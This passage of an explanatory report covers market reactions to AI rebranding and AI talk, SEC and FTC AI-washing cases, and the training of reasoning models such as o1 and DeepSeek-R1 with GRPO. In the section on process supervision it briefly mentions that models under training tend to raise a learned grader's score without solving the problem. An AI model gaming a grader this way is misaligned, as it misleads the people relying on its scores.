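Larger samples cover companies that announced blockchain projects without necessarily changing their names. CXO Advisory's *Stock Returns Around Blockchain Investment Announcements* summarises a paper by Don Autore, Nicholas Clarke and Danling Jiang on 207 American shares. They gained 15%, then lost 10 points of that over the next month, mostly among the "lottery-type" shares that people buy for a small chance of a huge gain. *I am a blockchain too* covers 713 announcements worldwide and reports an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day. Shares gained more after speculative announcements than after non-speculative ones, the opposite of what should happen if investors were rewarding technical work.

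Companies next adopted AI names. Lamont counted 33 such changes on major American exchanges between 2023 and April 2026, 17 of them in 2025. Some replaced names from the previous fashion, as when The NFT Gaming Company became Gaxos.ai and Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI. He knew of no spectacular price jumps among most of the companies. Wang counted 58 changes from 2021 onward and studied the 35 that did not involve a merger or acquisition. The mean cumulative abnormal return for these was between 21% and 29% over short windows, and the result held when they were compared with companies that had switched to non-AI names.

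A few extreme cases can inflate averages like these. If ten companies rename themselves and nine share prices don't change while the tenth rises 582%, the average gain is 58%. Wang's result held up after trimming the outliers, so they don't explain all of it.

In April 2026 Allbirds, a struggling maker of wool shoes, said it would become NewBird AI. Its shares rose 582% in a day, taking its market value from $22 million to $148 million. According to Fortune (2026), Allbirds had never sold an AI product and had no experience of running data centres. Myseum, a social media company with annual revenue of $550, followed within a day, saying it would become Myseum.AI, and its shares rose 129%. Lamont does not doubt that the two companies sincerely intend to change their business, but he finds the size of the price rise implausible, given how little investors had learned.

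Farran (2026), in *AI Rebrands*, tracked at least 28 American companies that had rebranded or pivoted towards AI since 2023. At their peaks they were worth a combined $8.7 billion more than in the week before the change, a rise of 106%. By July 2026 more than half of that gain had gone, and seven companies were worth less than before the change. The peak figure overstates the effect of rebranding, because almost any volatile share will at some point trade above its starting price. The group also includes former cryptocurrency miners such as Cipher Digital, which moved into data centres that large cloud companies want to rent, so part of the remaining gain may reflect a real change of business.

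The later falls may not mean that the AI label wore off, because companies that change their names are often in trouble already. GMT8 Press' *As soon as a name change, will it take off?* reports an analysis of 870 companies that had changed their names since 2017, not only to AI names. Their shares were down 18% on average after a year. The article doesn't identify the analysts, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a fair test of whether the effect of an AI name fades should compare those companies with others that changed their names.

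### Talking about AI without a new name

Most companies keep their names and talk about AI more. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what 721 American companies outside the technology sector said about building AI in-house with the people they employed. It used prepared remarks from quarterly earnings calls between 2016 and 2024, and employees' online résumés. Companies that talked more about AI tended to employ more AI specialists, because larger and richer companies did more of both. But an increase in a company's talk about AI did not predict that it would hire more specialists over the next two years.

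Li finds that one standard deviation more talk, roughly the gap between an average company and one that talks noticeably more, came with an extra 0.2% in share price over three days but a loss of 1.9% within a year. One standard deviation more hiring made no difference in the first three days but came with a gain of 9.3% after twelve months. For a company worth $5 billion, the figures for talk amount to an initial gain of $10 million and a later loss of $95 million, while the figure for hiring amounts to a gain of $465 million. The hiring figure is a correlation, and well-run companies may both hire AI specialists and do well for other reasons.

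A company raises money from a higher share price only when it sells new shares, so Li looked at earnings calls held in the week before a share sale. Companies talked about AI much more on those calls without hiring more specialists, and the share-price gain from that talk was about seven times as large as at other times. This is the most direct evidence that AI talk by itself raises money.

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found a similar pattern among companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. High scorers for AI washing had positive abnormal returns for three to six months after disclosure and negative ones over six to twelve months. Long-term investors such as social security funds visited the companies and sold. (The score multiplies AI keywords in financial reports by an AI model's rating of how exaggerated the investor slides are, so the finding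 depends partly on that model's judgement.)

A fashionable label doesn't always affect a company's share price, even when the label is new. Mirova's *A trillion dollars race, how ChatGPT affects stock prices* reports that companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers nearly the whole American stock market, mentioned ChatGPT in 59 filings between January and May 2023, and that only 23 of those filings moved the share price significantly.

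### Start-ups, and what counts as an AI company

Start-up investors can ask a company more questions than retail investors can. In interviews for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one founder said there is "more attraction from investors if you are labeled as a AI company". Another warned that a company with ".ai" in its name loses credibility if its predictions are poor, and a third described investors asking how the AI worked.

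In 2019 the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European Union countries and found no evidence of material AI use in about 40% of them. Other people, such as the compilers of start-up databases, had often applied the label, so many of the companies had not lied. MMC also reported that AI start-ups attracted 15% to 50% more money per funding round than other software companies, so mislabelled companies had little reason to correct the error.

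That survey is now out of date, because any software company can connect its product to a language model in an afternoon. "Uses AI" is therefore true of nearly all of them, and investors learn very little from it. The label may also raise less money than it once did. Sudarmaji (2026) compared funding across 15 industries and found almost no difference, with an average of $115 million for AI start-ups and $118 million for the rest. Averages that high suggest the companies in the sample had already succeeded, so the label could still help earlier start-ups that have little else to show.

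The more powerful label in 2025 was "agentic AI", meaning software that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. That June, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling it were genuine, and that others were "agent washing", or giving the new name to existing chatbots, assistants and office automation tools. The estimate may be roughly right, but Gartner sells advice on choosing suppliers and did not publish a list or test for checking the count.

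### What regulators have to prove

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought its first AI-washing cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Fortune treats these cases as the start of wider enforcement that later also involved the Federal Trade Commission and criminal prosecutors.

| Company | Who acted, and when | The claim | What they alleged | Result |
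|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, March 2024 | Its machine learning used clients' data to pick investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | SEC, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay | FTC, September 2024 | Its "robot lawyer" could stand in for a human one | It had never tested this | $193,000 payment |
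| Presto Automation | SEC, January 2025 | Its drive-through system removed the need for human order-takers | Most orders needed a human | Order, no penalty |
| Nate | SEC and federal prosecutors, April 2025 | Its app completed online purchases automatically | Workers in the Philippines did it by hand | Fraud charges against the founder |
| Workado | FTC, April 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | Order, no penalty |

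The SEC can win a case against an investment adviser without proving intent to deceive, by showing that a statement was misleading, that it mattered to clients and that the adviser was careless. The FTC has to show that a claim would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their decision. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, which is why DoNotPay's lack of testing was enough for a case.

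A criminal fraud conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant meant to deceive people to get money. Prosecutors said that Albert Saniger, Nate's founder, raised more than $42 million while knowing the app's automation rate was effectively zero. The other five companies in the table settled, so no court tested the agencies' evidence against them.

Cases of hidden human labour are simple because investigators can count the workers, although a count doesn't always settle the dispute. Risk Management Magazine's *Criminally Overhyped* (2026) cites reports that about 1,000 people in India checked nearly three-quarters of the transactions in Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops. Amazon called the reports erroneous and said the staff were reviewing the system, not watching every shop.

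Every claim in the table can be checked. "Uses machine learning on clients' data" is false if the code does no such thing, and "98% accurate" is false if a test gives 53%. But "intelligent" has no agreed threshold that a product could fail to meet. American courts call such language puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "Reasoning" is nearly as safe to claim, because a company could point to almost any intermediate steps in its model's output, and a regulator would have to prove that the word has a definite meaning that excludes them.

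A company that uses a vague label can still make false claims alongside it. For example, a statement that it trained the model by reinforcement learning on a million problems is either true or false. A label can also become a factual claim if an industry settles on a definition or the company publishes its own. Even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut it. Choosing a fashionable name, though, is legal. After Long Blockchain's share price rose, the SEC brought a case in 2021 against three people for insider trading around the announcement, not over the name.

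Companies therefore have a legal reason to be vague, since a precise technical description creates a risk that a label doesn't. Investors in a private company can protect themselves by having the technical description written into the investment contract as a warranty. If the description is false, they can sue for breach of contract without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

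## What changed technically when "reasoning models" appeared?

"Reasoning" may be too vague a word for a regulator to act on, but the companies that first sold reasoning models had made two specific changes. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write long intermediate text before answering, and they let it use much more computation on each question. Neither change required a new network design, and both trace back to a way of writing prompts.

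### Chain-of-thought prompting

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write one without further training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. An ordinary example would give only a question, such as how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, and its answer, 11. Their examples also included the steps (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), and the model imitated this format on a new question.

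Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math word problems. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with an ordinary prompt.

When a model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes an input to the next step. Writing more tokens also gives the model more computation before it answers. Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra computation alone explained the improvement by having a model write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. The model did no better than with an ordinary prompt. It also did no better when it wrote its steps after the answer, so the gain came from writing relevant steps before the answer.

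The idea of writing out steps predates the work of Wei and colleagues. They cite a 2017 model trained to write explanations of its answers, and *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes earlier work with "scratchpads" for intermediate computations. Wei and colleagues added the finding that a large enough model needs only a few examples in its prompt to write out steps.

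### o1 and test-time compute

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to make better use of its chain of thought. Its main evidence was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question paper for the strongest high-school students in the United States. OpenAI's text says that GPT-4o, its leading general model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on average. The detailed results were:

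| Model | One sample | Vote among 64 samples | Best of 1,000, chosen by a scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 13% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 45% | 57% | not reported |
| o1 | 74% | 83% | 93% |

In the vote, software collects 64 attempts at a problem and takes the most common answer. For the last column, a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts and picked one. Both methods use more test-time compute, which is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. The 93% result is real, but it took about a thousand times as much computation per question as the 74%.

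Voting added about 4 points to GPT-4o and 9 to o1, so repeated sampling explains little of the gap between them. The rest of the gap came from training and from the length of each attempt. The announcement doesn't report how many tokens either model used, so it doesn't separate these two effects.

A competitive programming result isolates the effect of test-time compute better because the model stayed the same. A version of o1 with extra programming training attempted the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. It scored 213 points when software chose which of its many candidate programs to submit. Choosing at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

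OpenAI also published two charts showing that o1's AIME accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies it by the same factor. A company could therefore keep raising accuracy in either way, but each further gain would take much more compute than the last.

OpenAI did not publish o1's training algorithm. It also showed users only a summary of the raw chain of thought, partly for competitive advantage, so outsiders had to guess how the model worked. *o1 a technical primer* considered four hypotheses and favoured the simplest, that reinforcement learning had made the model better at trying out approaches within its own text, without a separate search program. Four months after o1, a Chinese company published a method that worked in much this way.

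### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with open weights and a long technical paper that later appeared in *Nature*. (The imitators and the fall in share prices that followed are a separate story.) The cleanest experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a preliminary model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had gone through pre-training only, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on good answers. Training then repeated these steps:

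1. Software picks a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with hidden tests.
2. The model writes 16 different attempts. A short template asks for the reasoning first and then the answer, between markers.
3. A program checks each final answer. Correct attempts earn a reward, wrong ones do not, and there is a separate reward for following the format.
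4. The training algorithm makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, nobody checks the reasoning, so an attempt with a bad argument and a lucky answer earns the full reward. R1-Zero's training used 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

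### The arithmetic of GRPO

DeepSeek's algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1. It scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same question. If the rewards in the group are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

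Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other groups of eight work out like this:

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
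|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all attempts at a question fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The algorithm then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

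where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes attempt $y_i$ in response to question $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ shows how to change the parameters to make that attempt more probable, and the advantage determines how hard to push and which way. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a correct attempt pulls up all of them, including those in a pointless detour. Over millions of attempts, tokens that appear more often in correct answers gain on balance. If attempts that check their own arithmetic turn out right more often, checking becomes more common, although no one has rewarded checking.

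Two limits keep the updates stable. The algorithm stops adjusting an attempt's probability once it has changed by more than a set factor, and it penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. The value model is usually about as large as the main model, and prediction is hard when the main model may change course halfway through an answer. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this cuts the number of model copies in memory from three to two.

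GRPO uses less compute than PPO, but it may not produce more accurate models. When DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse with its default settings but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning of a single parameter.

### What the training produced

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer throughout. Taking a vote among 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. At step 8,200 DeepSeek raised the maximum length of each attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the score and the length jumped. So part of the final score depended on letting the model write more, as with o1.

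The word "wait" also suddenly became more frequent in R1-Zero's attempts. DeepSeek published one attempt in which the model stops, writes that it is having an "aha moment", and rechecks its algebra.

R1-Zero wrote text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly on tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore made R1 in four stages, starting again from the same base model. It first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable solutions, which people and another model had rewritten from R1-Zero's output. It then ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

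| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | AlpacaEval (how often a judge prefers its replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| After first fine-tuning | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

The finished R1 scored barely higher than R1-Zero on AIME and lower on the Chinese high-school olympiad, at 78.8% against 88.1%. But its ordinary replies were enormously better. People who liked R1 were responding partly to conventional fine-tuning, which the label "reasoning model" doesn't cover.

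### New parts and old parts

Most of the components already existed. Ronald Williams published the basic policy gradient method, which makes rewarded outputs more probable, in 1992. In STaR ("self-taught reasoner"), a method from 2022, a model writes solutions and is then trained on those that end in the right answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is similar, but the model also learns from its failures. GRPO was new, but its effect on accuracy seems small. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model with six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO. All six raised its score on a set of competition problems from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%.

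DeepSeek left out another existing component, process supervision, in which a separate model grades each step of a solution. OpenAI had published work on it in 2023. DeepSeek rejected learned graders for reasoning tasks because a model under training tends to find ways to raise its grade without solving the problem, and retraining the grader takes a lot of computation.

The new part was the combination and its scale. *DeepSeekMath* had already applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model, raising its GSM8K score from 82.9% to 88.2%. R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters, no earlier fine-tuning, and room for tens of thousands of tokens per attempt, and its AIME score rose fivefold. The contrast shows that the algorithm alone was not the breakthrough, but because the models and benchmarks differ, it doesn't show which of the three differences mattered most. Before R1, few people outside the leading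 companies knew that rewarding the final answer was enough to make a model that had only been pre-trained produce long, self-correcting solutions.

So "reasoning model" did refer to a technical change in how models were trained and run, whether or not "reasoning" is the right word for it.

### How much does reinforcement learning add?

DeepSeek's explanation is that pre-trained models already have a lot of potential for complex reasoning, and that reinforcement learning unlocks it. V3's pre-training text contained plenty of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. It also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says its web crawlers collected unintentionally. If the model already had the ability to reason, reinforcement learning might only select from what it could already write.

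Yue and colleagues tested this by giving the untrained model more attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Training can raise a model's pass@1, the share of problems it solves in one attempt, while lowering its pass@256, the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 60% of the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 30%, but its pass@256 has fallen from practically 100% to 50%.

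Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Both versions got the same prompt, with no worked examples. On 821 competition problems that the model hadn't trained on, a 7-billion-parameter model had these scores:

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
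| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In a similar comparison on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve 23 and the trained model 19, all of which the base model could also solve. To check whether the base model had just been guessing, the researchers read its solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems. For 24 of the 25 it had solved, at least one attempt contained a correct argument. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't expand the range of problems it can solve. Distillation did expand that range, and a model trained on R1's written solutions beat its base model however many attempts the two were given.

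The paper's claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large $k$ is a little stronger than its data support. On the 821 problems, three of the six algorithms ended slightly above the base model at 256 attempts, and on an easier benchmark GRPO finished ahead, at 97.2% against 96.2%. It is safer to say that base models catch up. The training is still useful, because a trained model is right 25% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 10% for the base model. Making 256 attempts only helps someone who can tell which one is right.

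#### Does a falling score at 256 attempts show that nothing was learned?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that it doesn't. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it is virtually certain to solve it in 256, so more training on that problem cannot improve pass@256. It can still make the model's attempts more alike, which costs it some of the rare successes elsewhere. In their experiment, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Meanwhile some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, though more dropped out. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (Their rewards are +1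 and −1, so a group of failures presumably still discourages what the model wrote, whereas in GRPO it would have no effect.)

Other researchers disagree about what longer training does. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes an early phase that narrows what a model can solve and a later one that can widen it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the base model, given 64 attempts at each problem, could solve all 29 that a short run had apparently "fixed". It also found that sustained training could add modest real improvements. The table from Yue and colleagues shows only the narrowing, but it stops at 450 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400.

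#### Can a model learn to solve problems it always fails?

Under ordinary GRPO this is nearly impossible, because when every sample in a group fails, every sample has zero advantage. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal version of the argument, in which no algorithm of this family makes progress if the base model cannot generate a correct answer. Strictly, that condition never holds, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. In practice, however, the model has to sample a correct answer during training, and a one-in-a-million chance is effectively zero.

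Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way around this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a Flash game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen a solution in pre-training. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles in one family in 128 attempts each, and training with ordinary GRPO did not improve it. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, for about 100 steps, before switching back to all-or-nothing rewards. For roughly 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply until it solved all of them.

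This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning can only select. It is fairly narrow, though, because the model trained on 742 puzzles of the same type as the test ones. In separate programming tasks about bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder and combined versions but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a similar result with mazes shown as images, where the base model failed 512 times in a row on mazes that the trained model sometimes solved.

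Help from a stronger model also works. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, followed by reinforcement learning, and repeated this three times. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But using a teacher's solutions is small-scale distillation, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve.

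#### What does the training change in the text?

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version on 120 AIME problems. The trained version scored 19.3% and the base model 10.0%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

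The trained model almost always began its solutions with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other help, raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a larger effect from fixing the first two tokens, which brought a base model close to its trained counterpart. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a second fixed token added nothing, so the size of the effect probably depends on the model and the problems. Rules for inserting "Wait" into the text didn't reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices, so "Wait" seems to accompany better solutions more than it causes them.

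Changing a few tokens can redirect a whole solution, though. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens. With some tokens borrowed from the trained model, they averaged 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504. Training therefore partly teaches the model to write longer answers, which cost more money each time someone uses it.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. All the starting models already wrote long chains of thought. Yang split each gain into finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. With enough tokens, most of the gain came from being right more often. Newly solvable problems never added more than 2.1 percentage points.

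Yang's results come from further reinforcement learning on models that were already reasoning models, so they don't measure the original step from GPT-4o to o1 or from V3-Base to R1-Zero. The other experiments also used models far smaller than R1. For small models trained with the standard recipe, the evidence fits well with Yue and colleagues' main finding that training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Sun and colleagues have shown that this is a limit of the recipe, not of reinforcement learning.

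The two sides also disagree about what counts as a new ability. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts before training and half the time afterwards, Yue and colleagues could say that the model could already solve it, and their opponents that it did so too rarely to be of use. The second description is more useful to a customer, but the first matters to a researcher who wants to know whether more of the same training will keep working, because training that only selects among solutions the model can already produce stops helping once the model produces them reliably.

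### Reasoning as a setting

By late 2026 most leading general models had incorporated the technique, and users or developers could choose how much of it to pay for. *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, on the programmer Simon Willison's website, compares drawings that several OpenAI models produced from the same request at each effort level. GPT-6 Astra used 1,906 output tokens (9.55 cents) at the lowest level and 12,638 (63.21 cents) at the highest. At 100 tokens a second, the shorter output would take about 19 seconds and the longer one just over two minutes.

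These are single runs, and the levels aren't exact. GPT-5.6 Sol used slightly more tokens at "medium" than at "high". Developers could turn reasoning off completely in Sol with the "none" setting, but not in Astra, the more expensive model.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), a blog post based on head-to-head coding contests between models, confirms that the 6.2 models wrote far fewer reasoning tokens than their opponents, while GPT-6 Astra had been about average. The blogger thinks that OpenAI tuned them to save money and reports that many users disliked the release. Fewer tokens could also mean that the models need less text to reach the same answers. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing accuracy on the same tasks at the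 same cost.

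## How did the reasoning label spread, and what money followed it?

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that Anthropic and Google had also already been promoting the "reasoning" skills of their models, which were then ordinary language models. OpenAI made the word the name of a category. Within a year, its main rivals had all released reasoning models, and most had then merged them into their general models.

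### From a separate series to a button

OpenAI (2024) presented o1-preview as the first in a new series of "reasoning models", reset its model numbering to 1, and said it would also keep developing the GPT series. It acknowledged that GPT-4o would be more capable for many common uses in the near term. Subscribers had to select o1-preview from a menu and could send it 30 messages a week.

The launch post said that "the reasoning model" had scored 83% on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad. The score came from the later o1, which customers couldn't use yet, with each answer chosen by a vote among 64 attempts.

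| Date | Model | Maker's term | How users got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | "reasoning model" | Separate series |
| 27 November 2024 | Qwen QwQ-32B-Preview | "reasoning capabilities" | Separate open-weight model |
| 19 December 2024 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | "thinking" | Separate experimental model |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | "reasoning" | Separate open-weight model |
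| January 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | "trained with RL" (reinforcement learning) | General model for text and images |
| 19 February 2025 | xAI Grok 3 (Think) | "reasoning" and "Think" | A button |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | "hybrid reasoning model" | A setting within one model |
| 25 March 2025 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | "thinking model" | Built in |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | "built-in thinking" | Automatic choice |

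Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, was the first of these imitators, releasing its model eleven weeks after o1. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called the model "clearly inspired" by OpenAI's work and quoted the launch text, which compared the model's growing understanding to a flower opening to the sun. Qwen's model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, was much more sober, warning that the model might switch languages unexpectedly or reason in circles without reaching an answer.

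Google preferred the label "thinking" to "reasoning". Its documentation, quoted by Willison (2024) in *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"*, described a model trained to generate its "thinking process" as part of the response. Journalists still used OpenAI's term. Albergotti (2024), in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 'reasoning' AI model*, wrote that the model used techniques pioneered by o1. Google used "reasoning" more vaguely. Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, defined it as the ability to analyse information, draw logical conclusions, take account of context and make informed decisions. A model could meet that definition without any reinforcement learning or long intermediate text, so "thinking" was Google's term for the technical change.

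By February 2025, a high score on the kind of test that launched the label no longer showed whether a reasoning model had produced it. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) lists Grok 3 with reasoning turned off among "non reasoning models", yet the model scored 52.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam on which o1-preview had solved 45% of the problems. Grok 3 had much more pre-training than earlier models, and the 2024 problems had been public for a year, so some of them may have been in its training data.

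Five days later Anthropic announced "the first hybrid reasoning model on the market". Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) argued that reasoning should be part of a general model because people use one brain for both quick answers and deep reflection. Whether it was first depends on whether Grok 3, with its Think button, counts as a hybrid model. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model* notes that OpenAI had recently announced plans for a similar design.

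Developers could cap Claude's thinking at any number of tokens up to 128,000. Output tokens still cost $15 per million, but thinking tokens counted as output. A 500-token answer therefore cost 0.75 cents without thinking and about 31 cents after 20,000 tokens of thinking.

Google said in March 2025 that it would build thinking into all its models. OpenAI, which had started the separate category, gave it up in August, when GPT‑5 replaced GPT‑4o and o3 as the default in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), a router chose between a fast model and a slower one, "GPT‑5 thinking", based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and phrases such as "think hard about this". OpenAI planned to merge the two models into one. Eleven months after o1, the label was a menu option for paying users.

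### What the imitators copied

OpenAI had not published its method, so nobody could copy it directly. Some companies worked out a similar training method and ran it at scale. Others trained models on text that a reasoning model had written, and a few reproduced only what the user sees.

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies, both belong among those that ran the training, and they published their methods in the same month. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, wrote that earlier published work on reinforcement learning had not produced competitive results, and reported matching o1. *DeepSeek-R1* also gives a direct comparison:

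| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025, average out of 15 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| Codeforces rating | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 had caught up in mathematics and competitive programming but knew fewer facts, which is what one would expect if the two companies used similar reinforcement learning on different pre-trained models. (The o1 figures are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from China.)

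Qwen followed in March 2025 with the final version of QwQ-32B and credited reinforcement learning for performance comparable to R1's. *QwQ-32B* (Willison, 2025) quotes Qwen's comparison of the model's 32 billion parameters with R1's 671 billion. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so QwQ-32B mostly saves memory rather than computation.

Google and Anthropic disclosed too little for outsiders to say exactly how they trained their first thinking models.

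#### Distillation

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 samples, then fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on them in two or three passes. The loss was the same as in pre-training, with the next token in R1's samples as the target.

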